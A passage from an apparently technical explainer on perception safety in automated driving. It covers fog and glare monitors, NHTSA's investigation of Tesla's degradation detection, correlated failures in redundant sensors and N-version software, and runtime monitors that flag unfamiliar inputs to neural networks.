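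At motorway speed, the monitor has to warn the driver before a hazard is in view, so it must respond to the fog rather than to an obstacle. Suppose a car at 25 m/s enters a fog bank in which visibility falls steadily from 400 to 80 metres within 8 seconds. If the monitor starts the 4-second handover when visibility reaches 200 metres, the driver takes control one second after visibility has fallen to 80 metres. If it starts at 300 metres, the driver takes control 1.5 seconds before that point, with about 140 metres still visible. However, the 300-metre threshold would also trigger alerts in mist that never becomes dangerous.

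### The NHTSA investigation of Tesla's degradation detection

The US regulator's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system is about this kind of monitor. According to NHTSA, Tesla began replacing cameras and radar with cameras alone in mid-2021. It developed a "degradation detection system" for the camera-only setup and installed it through a software update. The system is meant to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver.

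In a post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, explained dropping radar by saying that vision had become so good that radar reduced the signal-to-noise ratio. In private messages reported in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), he conceded that vision with high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone, but said that no such radar existed at the time. Electrek disputes this and says it had pointed him to existing models.

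NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE24031 on 17 October 2024 to assess whether Tesla's FSD could detect poor visibility and respond appropriately. It had found four reports of crashes in which a Tesla with FSD engaged entered an area of reduced visibility due to conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one crash the car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury. The evaluation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

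On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. That figure includes all vehicles with FSD in the affected model years, which now extend to newer ones, whether or not they malfunctioned. By then the agency had identified nine crashes, still with one death. In the crashes it reviewed, the alerts had come late or not at all. It also planned to examine six more recent incidents that might be related.

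Tesla began developing an update to its degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted its report of the fatal crash of 28 November 2023. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it at the time. Even in those three, an earlier alert might still have come too late for the driver to avoid the crash.

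These nine crashes can't provide a failure rate. Tesla said limitations in its data and labels prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. The investigation also starts from crashes, so it doesn't count the times when the system detected glare and the driver took over safely. In July the agency asked for the monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help in calculating a rate but wouldn't show how many of those miles the cars drove in fog or low sun.

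NHTSA has not found a safety defect in the vehicles. It made findings about what happened in the crashes it reviewed, but its wider conclusion is that the data "raise concerns" about the system, both as Tesla first deployed it and as later updated. According to Electrek, an engineering analysis is the last step before the agency closes a case or presses for a recall.

#### The July 2026 information request

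Several of the 24 requests in NHTSA's letter of 2 July 2026 correspond to parts of the warning-time budget. Tesla has to state how long the system takes to recognise the condition after an obscured area comes into view, how long it then takes to decide whether to stay engaged, when it alerts the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages. The agency also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise, how far it can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare, and what research Tesla has on drivers' reaction times.

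NHTSA asks for the studies behind Tesla's 2024 decision to change the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and remove the chime. A driver who is looking elsewhere can easily miss a silent message on a screen, so the change could make drivers slower to respond. The agency also asks how Tesla reduced unnecessary braking in poor visibility and whether this made the system miss more real problems. Tesla's advertising may also give drivers who believe it less reason to take over in fog. The letter lists 15 public statements, including one that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions".

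NHTSA's fourth request concerns "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla submitted during the preliminary evaluation. NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, and demands the related tests, reports and internal messages. The document's contents are not public. Electrek, guessing from the title, believes it almost certainly analyzes situations that radar detects but cameras miss.

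The letter also requires Tesla to provide evidence on "direct photon counting", the remedy for glare that the company described in an April 2025 earnings call, including how it works, which cars have it and whether it would have improved detection in each crash. Fog and dust are a different problem because they scatter light before it reaches the camera, so measuring the remaining light more precisely can recover only part of what they hide.

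Tesla had until 12 August to respond, but on 6 August NHTSA extended the deadline for eight of the requests to 23 September (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). These include the requests about "Radar Saves Us", photon counting and the details of each crash. Responses about recognition times and the changed alert were still due on 12 August. Digital Trends' October overview reports no outcome and still lists the March upgrade as the latest step in the case.

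Tesla's answers may also remain confidential. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the agency's page for the investigation were either completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. To judge the monitor, outsiders would need the figures requested in the July letter on how often it correctly recognised poor visibility, missed it or raised a false alarm.

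### When the monitor depends on the impaired sensor

A camera-only system has to judge from the camera's own images whether they are degraded. This works when the degradation is obvious, such as a large white patch. It is much harder when the degraded image looks like a normal image of something else. For example, fog that hides a stopped car can produce an image of a grey, empty road, and the detector's output (no vehicles ahead) is the same as it would be if the road were empty.

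The monitor's mistakes can also coincide with the detector's. Suppose that in 1,000 encounters in low sun, the detector misses 40 cars and the monitor raises an alert in 90% of encounters. If the two were independent, 4 missed cars would go without an alert. But if most of the misses come from small patches of glare that cover only the distant car, and the monitor flags just half of these cases, about 20 missed cars would go without an alert, even with the same overall alert rate of 90%.

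Training a second neural network to recognise bad images doesn't remove the dependence, since it receives the same pixels. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* excludes learned detectors of unfamiliar inputs from its method because such a detector would need its own training, assurance and operational design domain. Changes to the camera can also make the monitor's thresholds unsuitable. If photon counting alters how glare appears in the image, for example, the old thresholds may no longer fit. NHTSA asks Tesla whether it adjusted the thresholds.

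Developers can reduce the problem by treating a missing measurement as a warning. If the fog monitor relies on a lane marking at 40 metres and can't detect one, it can report visibility as below 40 metres until there is evidence to the contrary. This errs on the side of safety, but the car will also slow down on roads with worn markings.

A map provides a reference that doesn't depend on the current image. If it shows a road sign 60 metres ahead and the camera can't find the sign, visibility may be poor, or a lorry may be hiding the sign. The monitor might therefore wait until three signs in a row are missing. With signs every 200 metres, a car travelling at 25 m/s needs 16 seconds to get from the first to the third, twice as long as the fog bank in the earlier example took to close in.

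The driver is not a fully independent check either, because low sun dazzles people as well as cameras. Many drivers also put on sunglasses. Tesla watches the driver's face and eyes with a cabin camera, but according to Digital Trends, the owner's manual states that this monitoring does not activate if sunglasses hide the eyes. The same sun can therefore impair the forward camera, the driver's vision and the car's check that the driver is watching the road.

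## Redundant sensors and why their errors are not independent

A second kind of sensor, or modality, can help where a monitor on the camera fails, because the second sensor doesn't depend on the same light. When a low sun blinds the camera, radar can still measure the distance to the car ahead. How much this lowers the risk depends on how often both sensors miss the same object, which developers find much harder to establish than each sensor's own miss rate.

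### What camera, radar and lidar measure

A camera records the brightness and colour of the light arriving from each direction. Of the three sensors, it captures the finest detail and is the only one that can tell a red traffic light from a green one. But a single image doesn't measure distance directly, so software has to infer it, for example from an object's apparent size. In the earlier glare example, a car 80 metres away appeared 45 pixels wide. If the detector draws the box two pixels too narrow, the car seems almost 4 metres farther away.

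Lidar measures distance precisely, by day or night, by timing how long a laser pulse takes to reach an object and return, which is about 0.53 microseconds for a car 80 metres away. But the measured points spread out with distance. Neighbouring beams separated by 0.2° are 35 centimetres apart at 100 metres, so a pedestrian half a metre wide may reflect only one or two of them in each row.

Radar sends out radio waves and uses their reflections to measure an object's distance and closing speed. An approaching object raises the frequency of the reflected wave. At 77 GHz, a common frequency for car radar, a closing speed of 25 m/s raises it by about 12.8 kHz. Radar is worse at telling apart objects in different directions. If it can only distinguish objects at least 4° apart, two objects 80 metres away have to be 5.6 metres apart, more than the width of a motorway lane. Radar can pick out a moving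 car by its speed, but it may merge a stopped car with the guard rail beside it because both have the same closing speed. Many radars also measure height poorly, so a bridge over the road can look like an obstacle on it.

| Sensor | Measures directly | What degrades it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Brightness and colour in each direction | Darkness, glare, fog, dirt on the lens |
| Lidar | Distance and direction | Fog, heavy rain, dust, very dark or mirror-like surfaces |
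| Radar | Distance and closing speed | Reflections from metal structures, objects that reflect radio waves weakly, wet snow on the cover |

*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* uses the term incomplete redundancy, taken from Cassel and others, for sensors that each preserve a different part of the information the vehicle needs. It recommends judging redundancy by the capabilities and failure conditions that the sensors cover, not by the number of sensors. Coverage can also vary around the vehicle. A car with cameras on every side and one forward radar has two ways to detect a stopped car ahead, but only one way to detect a cyclist beside it.

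### Where the data come together

Perception software can combine sensor data at three stages. In raw-data fusion, it merges the measurements, for instance by giving each lidar point the colour of the matching camera pixel, and a single network processes the result. In feature fusion, separate networks convert each sensor's data into features, which are numbers that describe what the network has detected at each location. The software places the features on a common map, and a shared network detects objects on it. In object-list fusion, each sensor has its own complete detector, and the software combines the resulting lists of objects.

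Combining the sensors' data early preserves weak evidence. Suppose there is a 9% chance of a car at some distant spot (odds of 1 to 10), and the camera picks up a faint pattern that is four times as likely with a car there as without one. The odds rise to 4 to 10, a probability of 29%. Lidar finds equally faint evidence. If the system requires a probability of 50% to report a car, separate camera and lidar detectors will both discard it. A network that receives both pieces of evidence can multiply the two factors of four, if the evidence is independent, and reach odds of 16 to 10, or 62%.

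A network that fuses camera and lidar data is a single point of failure. If it has never learned to recognise an overturned lorry, it may miss one even when both sensors supply good data. If the camera fails, the network receives combinations of features unlike those in its training, and it may do worse than a detector trained on lidar alone. Developers can reduce the effect of losing a sensor by hiding one sensor's data at random during training. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) points out that a single network that fuses all the sensors can only be tested directly, as a whole, because it has no separate channels.

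Object-list fusion keeps the detectors separate, but software must decide which entries describe the same object. To do this, it must know where each sensor points and when it took its measurement. An error of 1° in a sensor's assumed direction shifts the reported position of a car 80 metres away by 1.4 metres. A delay of 0.1 seconds shifts it by 2.5 metres at a closing speed of 25 m/s. If the software only matches entries within 2 metres of each other, this delay alone makes one car appear as two, each reported by a single sensor.

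*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* warns that every sensor can appear healthy even when the calibration is wrong. Some fusion software gives less weight to a sensor that seems degraded, but it can't correct a calibration offset unless something monitors the calibration. Software faults such as frozen frames also corrupt the data before fusion. For example, a frozen camera channel that keeps sending its last image of an empty road looks as if it is working.

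### Rules for combining separate channels

If the vehicle brakes when either of two channels detects an obstacle, it misses the obstacle only when both channels miss it, but it also brakes for false detections from either one. If it requires both channels to agree, it ignores most false detections but misses any obstacle that either channel misses. Two-out-of-three voting requires any two of three channels to agree.

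Suppose that each channel misses one obstacle in 1,000 and reports a false one in one of every 1,000 situations where the road is clear. If all these errors are independent, the rules compare as follows:

| The vehicle brakes if | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Its only channel detects an obstacle | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Either of two channels does | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 2 in 1,000 |
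| Both of two channels do | About 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Two of three channels do | About 3 in 1,000,000 | About 3 in 1,000,000 |

Voting is attractive because it keeps both kinds of error low, but it requires a third complete channel.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes the safety work behind BMW's first system that lets the driver look away from the road, includes an illustrative calculation for three such channels. In 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of them. A sensor with no misses in 1,000 encounters isn't perfect, so the calculation adds one miss and two encounters to each record. This gives failure probabilities of 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. The vote fails if at least two sensors miss the pedestrian:

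P(vote fails) = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

The developers would need about 100,000 encounters without failure to reach the same estimate by testing the complete system. The calculation reduces the test data needed by a factor of 100, but only if the three sensors fail independently.

### How correlation limits the benefit

Let F₁ be 1 if the first channel misses an object and 0 if it doesn't, and let F₂ do the same for the other channel. Their averages are the miss probabilities p₁ and p₂. The product F₁F₂ is 1 only when both channels miss, so its average is P(both). Statisticians define the correlation ρ as the amount by which P(both) exceeds p₁p₂, divided by the standard deviations of F₁ and F₂:

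ρ = (P(both) − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Solving for the joint failure gives

P(both) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

With p₁ = p₂ = 10⁻³ and no correlation, both channels miss the same object one time in a million. With a correlation of 0.1, the second term is about 10⁻⁴, much larger than the first, so both channels miss the same object about one time in 10,000, roughly a hundred times as often.

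When both channels have the same small miss probability p, the formula reduces to roughly ρ × p. With a correlation of 0.1, the second channel misses about one in ten of the objects the first one misses, so adding it makes misses ten times rarer. If developers then make both channels ten times better and the correlation stays the same, joint failures become ten times rarer, whereas they would become a hundred times rarer if the errors were independent.

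A low correlation can also be misleading when one channel is much better than the other. Suppose a camera misses one object in 10,000 and a radar misses one in 100, including every object the camera misses. The radar adds no protection, but the correlation is only about 0.1. The share of one channel's misses that the other catches is more useful for a safety argument.

Correlation affects voting in the same way. If the errors of each pair of sensors in the BMW example had a correlation of 0.1, the probability that the vote fails would be between 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ and 5.7 × 10⁻⁴, depending on how often all three sensors miss together. That is at least 25 times the estimate that assumes independent errors.

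### Knight and Leveson's software experiment

Engineers encountered this problem in ordinary software long before they used learned perception. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and a voter compares the results. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much for too long. Swedish State Railways used two programs for signalling around Gothenburg and switched the signals to red if they disagreed. Both designs catch an error in one program, but not an identical error in both.

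Knight and Leveson found in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) that separately written programs did not fail independently, contrary to what supporters of multi-version programming had assumed. They asked students at two universities to write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran a million further tests and checked the results against a separate, heavily tested version.

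Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded in more than 99.9% of the tests. Given these failure rates, if their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together in about 130 of the million tests. They did so in 1,255 tests, and in two of these, eight programs failed at once.

One shared mistake was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle between them is 0° or 180°, but more than one programmer forgot the 180° case. In a million tests, one version failed 231 times because of this and another failed 37 times, and the first version failed on all 37 of those tests too. If the failures had been independent, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than 0.01. The programmers hadn't copied from each other, but part of the problem was easy to get wrong.

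Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misrepresenting it. The original paper says that the result may not extend to other programs, and that N-version programming can still improve reliability, though by less than it would if the versions failed independently. The programs were also small, with at most 1,004 lines of code.

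Testing can't easily justify the assumption that errors are independent. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a NASA paper, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require. They also consider the subjective arguments for independence too weak to accept it as an axiom.

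### Why different sensors miss the same objects

Camera, radar and lidar work by different physics, so there is more reason to expect independence from them than from 27 programs written to one specification. But they all travel through the same weather. Suppose heavy snow falls during 1% of encounters and makes each of two sensors miss one object in ten, while in other weather they miss almost nothing. Each sensor then misses about one object in 1,000 overall. Even if the sensors are completely independent within the snow, both miss an object there once in 100 encounters, which makes

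P(both) = 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴

This is the same joint failure rate as with a correlation of 0.1. The correlation comes entirely from averaging over good and bad weather. Excluding heavy snow from the operating domain would remove nearly all of these joint failures, so an operating limit can prevent more joint failures than a better sensor.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* accounts for dependence between sensor errors by estimating the sensors' performance separately for each scenario. Its example is a stationary object, which may be harder for several sensors to detect than a moving one. It also recommends keeping a weak influence in the model if it affects several channels at once, because small effects that coincide can matter more than a large effect on one sensor.

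Some objects are difficult for every sensor. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), a paper from the driving-technology company Mobileye, gives a mattress that fell from a truck as an example of an obstacle that perception has to report. A mattress reflects radio waves weakly, lies too low to return many lidar points from far away, and rarely appears in training images.

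Training can also correlate the errors of detectors that use different sensors. If annotators draw boxes on camera images and software transfers the boxes to the lidar data, a cyclist hidden by glare is missing from both sets of labels. Both detectors then learn to treat such a cyclist as background, although the lidar may have measured the cyclist clearly.

#### Measured correlations between neural networks

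Gottschalk and colleagues measured how strongly training links the errors of neural networks, using small public image collections rather than road scenes. Two networks trained to recognise handwritten letters from the same data had an error correlation of 0.71. Changing the architecture or starting weights made almost no difference. Training the networks on separate halves of the data lowered the correlation to about 0.58. On photographs of animals and vehicles, the same split lowered it from about 0.73 to about 0.65.

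An error correlation of 0.58 removes much of the expected benefit of redundancy. Each letter-reading network was wrong on about 10.4% of the images. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1.1%, but the joint-failure formula gives about 6.5%.

Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to train the networks to make different mistakes by adding a penalty during training. A moderate penalty improved the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point. A very strong one brought the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from more than 91% to about 72%, too large a loss for the lower correlation to be worthwhile.

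Giving the networks different inputs helped more. When five networks saw the same three-dimensional digit from five different angles, as a simple imitation of different sensors, the average correlation fell to about 0.24. All five were still wrong on about 3% of the digits, roughly 30 times as often as if their errors had been independent (about 0.1%, the product of their individual error rates).

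Camera and radar differ more than five views of a digit do, so their errors may well be less correlated than those of these networks. But the experiment left out weather, dirt and shared timing, which can affect several sensors at once on the road. To measure the effect on a real vehicle, developers can record all sensors together in snow or fog and count how many of the objects missed by the camera are detected by the others. They can then remove one sensor's data from the same recordings to see how much the system depends on it.

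### Voting in the Connected Dependability Cage

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares several learned detectors while the car is driving. Its "Function Monitor" first calculates a safe zone around the car from the car's speed, steering angle, braking distance and size. The monitor ignores objects outside this zone because the sensors have different ranges, and their detections would constantly differ for distant objects that don't matter yet.

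Inside the zone, the monitor compares the class, distance and size that each detector reports. The system passes on an object only if a majority of the detectors confirm it. If the differences exceed set limits, the monitor raises a safety flag, excludes the inconsistent detector and records the data for later training. Aslam and colleagues take the limits from a hazard analysis. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (2024), which describes an earlier version, sets them by empirical tests during development.

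The experimenters fitted a Volkswagen ID.3 with cameras and lidar and drove it in a car park towards a box with a picture of a car on it. The camera detector classified the picture as a truck, while the lidar detector recorded a few points and assigned no class. When the box entered the safe zone, the monitor flagged the disagreement and the car made an emergency stop.

The comparison worked in this simple case, but Aslam and colleagues call the test a qualitative assessment and report no rates of missed or false alerts, so it doesn't establish how often the comparison works. With only two detectors, a majority requires both to agree, so the monitor could detect an error but not identify which detector had made it. Stopping was right in either case because the box was a real obstacle.

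Such a comparison also can't flag an object that both detectors miss. In dense fog, the camera and the lidar might both report an empty road, and the monitor would detect no disagreement. The design includes a backup that doesn't use machine learning and looks for simple shapes in the lidar data, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. This would help with objects that the learned detectors don't recognise, but fog would impair both the backup and the lidar detector. Aslam and colleagues haven't yet tested the automatic switch to this backup.

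Comparing sensors can also reduce a vehicle's availability. *The Safety Shell* (2023) describes a related arrangement that compares unlike perception channels, and identifies this as its main drawback, because many insignificant differences can trigger the fallback and stop the vehicle. If a car has ten encounters an hour and an insignificant difference triggers the fallback in one of every 1,000, it makes a needless stop every 100 hours on average. A thousand such cars, each driving ten hours a day, would make about 100 needless stops a day.

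### Mobileye's case for separate channels

Mobileye divides perception into one subsystem that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar. Each builds a complete model of the surroundings. In *AV Safety Demands True Redundancy*, the company describes running a separate fleet of development cars for each subsystem to make sure that each can drive by itself.

Mobileye's *True Redundancy* argues mainly that separate sensor channels reduce the data needed for testing. It states that because the two channels use different sensors, the probability that both miss a critical object is the product of their individual miss probabilities. It concludes that tens of thousands of hours of data can validate each channel, whereas a system that fuses the sensors early would need hundreds of millions of hours after every software update.

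If two redundant sensor channels each fail once in 10,000 hours and their failures are independent, both fail within the same hour once in 100 million hours. But if the second channel also fails in one of every ten hours in which the first does, both fail within the same hour once in 100,000 hours. Assuming independence would then underestimate the rate of joint failure by a factor of 1,000, and testing each channel separately for 10,000 hours would not reveal the error.

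Developers could check the independence assumption by counting how often the other channel fails when the camera channel does. By the rule of three, 300 independent camera failures without a joint failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the other channel fails in at most 1% of camera failures. At one camera failure per 10,000 hours, collecting 300 takes 3 million hours. Showing that the share is as low as independence requires, one in 10,000, would take 30,000 camera failures and 300 million hours. Gottschalk and colleagues also show mathematically that proving the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the complete system.

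Mobileye publishes no measured rate of joint failures on its pages about the method. Its claim that both channels sense "all elements of the environment" is too strong, because its 2017 paper counts traffic lights among these elements, and neither radar nor lidar can detect their colour. If the camera channel misreads a red light, the radar and lidar channel has no measurement that could reveal the error. Within the camera subsystem, Mobileye detects vehicles in two ways, by recognising their appearance and by triangulating their distance from several cameras. Each method can catch the other's mistakes, but both fail when the sun saturates the cameras.

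The design has advantages even if the product rule fails. Engineers can test each channel separately, find its weaknesses and look for those that overlap. If one channel fails, the car can drive using the other. In contrast, Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, argues that a car with early fusion would have to stop immediately. A second channel that catches 90% of the first one's misses also makes missed objects ten times rarer, which is useful, though the improvement is far smaller than it would be if the channels' errors were independent.

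### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Elon Musk blamed radar for noise when Tesla removed it. He has also argued that sensors that disagree create ambiguity, because the software has to decide which one to use.

The argument about noise is correct for badly designed fusion. Suppose the camera measures an object's sideways position with a typical error of 0.3 metres and the radar with an error of 2 metres. If the software simply averages them, and the errors are independent, the result has an error of

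√(0.3² + 2²) / 2 ≈ 1.0 m

which is more than three times worse than the camera alone. But software can give each measurement a weight that depends on its precision. With the best weights, the error is

√(1 / (1/0.3² + 1/2²)) ≈ 0.297 m

so the radar helps very slightly. For distance, where radar is usually the more precise sensor, the improvement can be large. Adding a sensor therefore doesn't have to make the estimate worse, provided the software knows how precise each sensor currently is. If it keeps assuming an error of 0.3 metres for a camera blinded by the sun, it will trust the wrong sensor.

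Disagreement about whether an object exists is harder to resolve. A radar that mistakes bridges for obstacles might produce 50 false reports for every stopped car that the camera misses. If the car brakes hard for every report, it brakes needlessly 50 times for each stopped car it avoids this way, and some of those stops could cause a rear-end crash. The radar provides no benefit if the car always follows the camera. This is a strong argument against letting either sensor trigger the brakes on its own when a good camera is paired with a poor radar.

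When the camera and radar disagree, the software can brake gently while it collects more measurements, then decide which sensor to trust. Braking at 2 m/s² for one second reduces the speed by only 7 km/h. A radar with finer angular resolution would also raise fewer false alarms, which is consistent with Musk's private concession about high-resolution radar. Removing the radar eliminates the disagreement, but the camera's error remains and the car has less information for detecting it.

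A better argument for Tesla's approach is that improving the cameras might achieve as much as adding a sensor. If a second sensor catches 90% of the camera's misses, a camera with a tenth as many misses is just as good. Such an improvement may be realistic for glare, if Tesla's photon-counting technique works as the company claims, but less so for fog or dust. Radar might have detected some of the vehicles that the cameras missed in the crashes NHTSA reviewed, but we can't tell how many from the crashes alone.

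To settle the question, engineers would have to run radar alongside the cameras in those conditions and count how many camera misses the radar catches and how many false alarms it adds. Tesla's unpublished document "Radar Saves Us" may contain such a comparison.

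## Monitors that watch the model's input and behaviour

Engineers can also look for perception errors without comparing sensors. A monitor on a single camera can check the image before it reaches the detector, the detector's intermediate values, or its list of detected objects. This takes computing power but no extra sensor. Developers first have to decide whether the monitor should flag unfamiliar inputs or wrong outputs.

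### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs on which it gives the correct answer:

scope of f = {x : f(x) is the correct answer for x}

An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor should reject inputs that the model gets wrong, whereas an out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor should reject inputs from outside the training data's distribution. A perfect OMS monitor would need the correct answer for every input, so nobody can build one, but developers can use labelled test images to measure how close a monitor comes.

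Out-of-distribution inputs are hard to define. Guérin and colleagues brightened small photographs of animals and vehicles that a network had classified with 93.7% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2 and to 37.9% at a factor of 4. No particular factor marks the point where the images become unfamiliar. A monitor that rejected every image at factor 2 would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one.

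Models also fail on familiar images. One network in the study misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it had been trained on. Guérin and colleagues knew where each image came from, so they could simulate a perfect OOD detector. They tested it with two network designs and 27 sets of unusual images. Some sets showed only classes that the network had never learned, so every answer on them was wrong. Even with those sets, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases, because those errors occurred on familiar images. It did worse on images that had been blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated.

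An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector could miss a far larger share of a network's errors on the road than in a test. Suppose the network is wrong on 5% of familiar images and on every unfamiliar one. In a test with 10,000 images of each kind, a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of the 10,500 errors, or 95%. But if on the road only one image in 100 is unfamiliar, the network makes 595 errors in 10,000 images, and the detector catches only 100 of them, or 17%.

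Guérin and colleagues conclude that developers should judge every monitor by the model errors it catches, and *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same rule. Dario and colleagues also classify monitors by the data they use. They call a monitor an "OOD monitor" if it uses only the input, and an "OMS monitor" if it uses the model's internal values or output. An OMS monitor could raise an alarm because the image is strange or because the model interpreted an ordinary image poorly.

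### Brightness, saturation, entropy and edges

The simplest OOD monitor reduces each image to a few numbers. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, use four of them for a camera that looks for people on an air taxi's landing site:

- Brightness is the average lightness of the pixels.
- Saturation here means how vivid the colours are. (It has nothing to do with the saturated pixels that glare causes.)
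- Entropy measures how varied the image is. If pᵢ is the share of pixels with grey level i, it is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, which is 0 for a uniformly grey image and 8 if all 256 levels are equally common.
- Edge amount measures how much of the image consists of sharp boundaries, which blur and fog reduce.

Torens and colleagues apply fixed limits to these properties to remove very dark or blurred images, and separately compare them with the training data. Dario and colleagues do the second for runway images. They calculate the four properties for every training image and fit a beta distribution to each, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1:

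density(x) = x^(a−1) × (1 − x)^(b−1) / B(a, b)

The numbers a and b set the curve's shape, and B(a, b) makes the total probability 1. The monitor then rejects an image if any property falls in the tail of its curve, for example the most extreme 1%.

Suppose the training images have an average brightness of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. One way to fit the curve is to match these two values, which gives a = b = 12. Cutting off 1% at each end leaves a permitted range of about 0.27 to 0.73. An image with a brightness of 0.80 fails the check, even if the detector could have handled it. If the monitor checks four properties and cuts 2% for each, it can reject up to 8% of images that are just like the training data.

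This monitor can't detect anything that leaves the four numbers unchanged. The small patch of glare in the earlier example, which hid a whole car, covered less than 0.2% of the image, so it could raise the average brightness by at most 0.002. A kangaroo on the road changes the numbers no more than a cow does. Because the monitor checks each property separately, it also misses odd combinations, such as a fairly dark image with unusually many edges, if each value is within its range.

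#### Monitors for unfamiliar content

Catching the kangaroo requires a monitor that responds to what the image shows. One common design is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. Engineers train it on ordinary images only, so it should rebuild unusual ones badly. The monitor flags an image if

‖original − rebuilt image‖² > threshold

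where the left side adds up the squared differences over all pixels.

The Connected Dependability Cage, the system that made a Volkswagen stop for a picture of a car, also has an "Anomaly Monitor" that draws on autoencoders and related networks. In a second car-park test, Aslam and colleagues had a person lie on the ground in front of the car. The training data contained pedestrians but none lying down, and the monitor flagged the person and the car made an emergency stop. After retraining with the recorded scene, the perception model recognised the person as a pedestrian and the monitor no longer raised an alarm.

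The cycle should work this way, but testing the model on the scene used for retraining can't show that it would recognise a different person lying on a different road. Retraining could also make the monitor stop flagging such scenes before the detector handles them reliably, so the detector's remaining errors would no longer raise an alarm.

Developers can't measure in general how much unfamiliar content a monitor catches. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) explains that they can estimate its false-alarm rate from ordinary data, but have no representative sample of everything outside the intended scope. Detection rates are easier to estimate for simple checks. In the paper's example, half of all cases outside a component's intended scope come from vehicles driving outside Germany. A check that detects 99% of those catches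 49.5% of all out-of-scope cases.

### Boxes around internal features

A neural network processes an image in layers, each of which produces a list of numbers. In the last few layers, images of the same class tend to produce similar numbers. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, use this to recognise unusual behaviour:

1. Run the trained network on its training images and record the values in one of the last layers.
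2. Keep only the images that the network classified correctly.
3. Within each class, group similar lists of values into clusters.
4. For each cluster, store the lowest value lᵢ and the highest value uᵢ of every neuron i. Together these limits form a box.
5. During operation, accept a prediction only if the new values fit into at least one box of the predicted class, so that lᵢ ≤ vᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every neuron.

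In the paper's two-neuron example, the box for one class runs from 0 to 0.04 for the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 for the second. The monitor accepts that class if a new image produces the values 0.02 and 0.35, but rejects it if the values are 0.10 and 0.35, because 0.10 is outside the first neuron's range.

Dario and colleagues adapt the method to a runway detector by recording the values behind each detection and building the boxes only from correct detections. Leaving out the errors helps because misclassified images are often outliers that stretch the boxes. In experiments by Guérin and colleagues, leaving them out raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77% on average, and about 68% of alarms were justified either way.

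A strict box rejects many ordinary images if the network has many neurons. Suppose the box records each neuron's lowest and highest values over 1,000 training images. A new value from the same distribution is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,001 values, so the chance that it is the lowest or highest is 2/1,001, or about 0.2%. With 100 neurons that vary independently, the chance that at least one falls outside its range is 18%. If the monitor tolerates two violations, as *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes, the false-alarm rate drops to about 0.1%. Real neurons don't vary independently, so developers have to find the right tolerance by testing.

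Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, turn the number of violations into a score:

score = smallest number of values outside their limits, over all boxes of the predicted class

An image that violates 2 limits of one box and 15 of another gets a score of 2. Developers can then choose the threshold, and the score can cover several layers.

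A box can't reveal an error that produces values inside it. Henzinger and colleagues point out that values outside a box definitely differ from those recorded, but that values inside it don't guarantee a correct prediction, because the box also includes empty space between the training examples.

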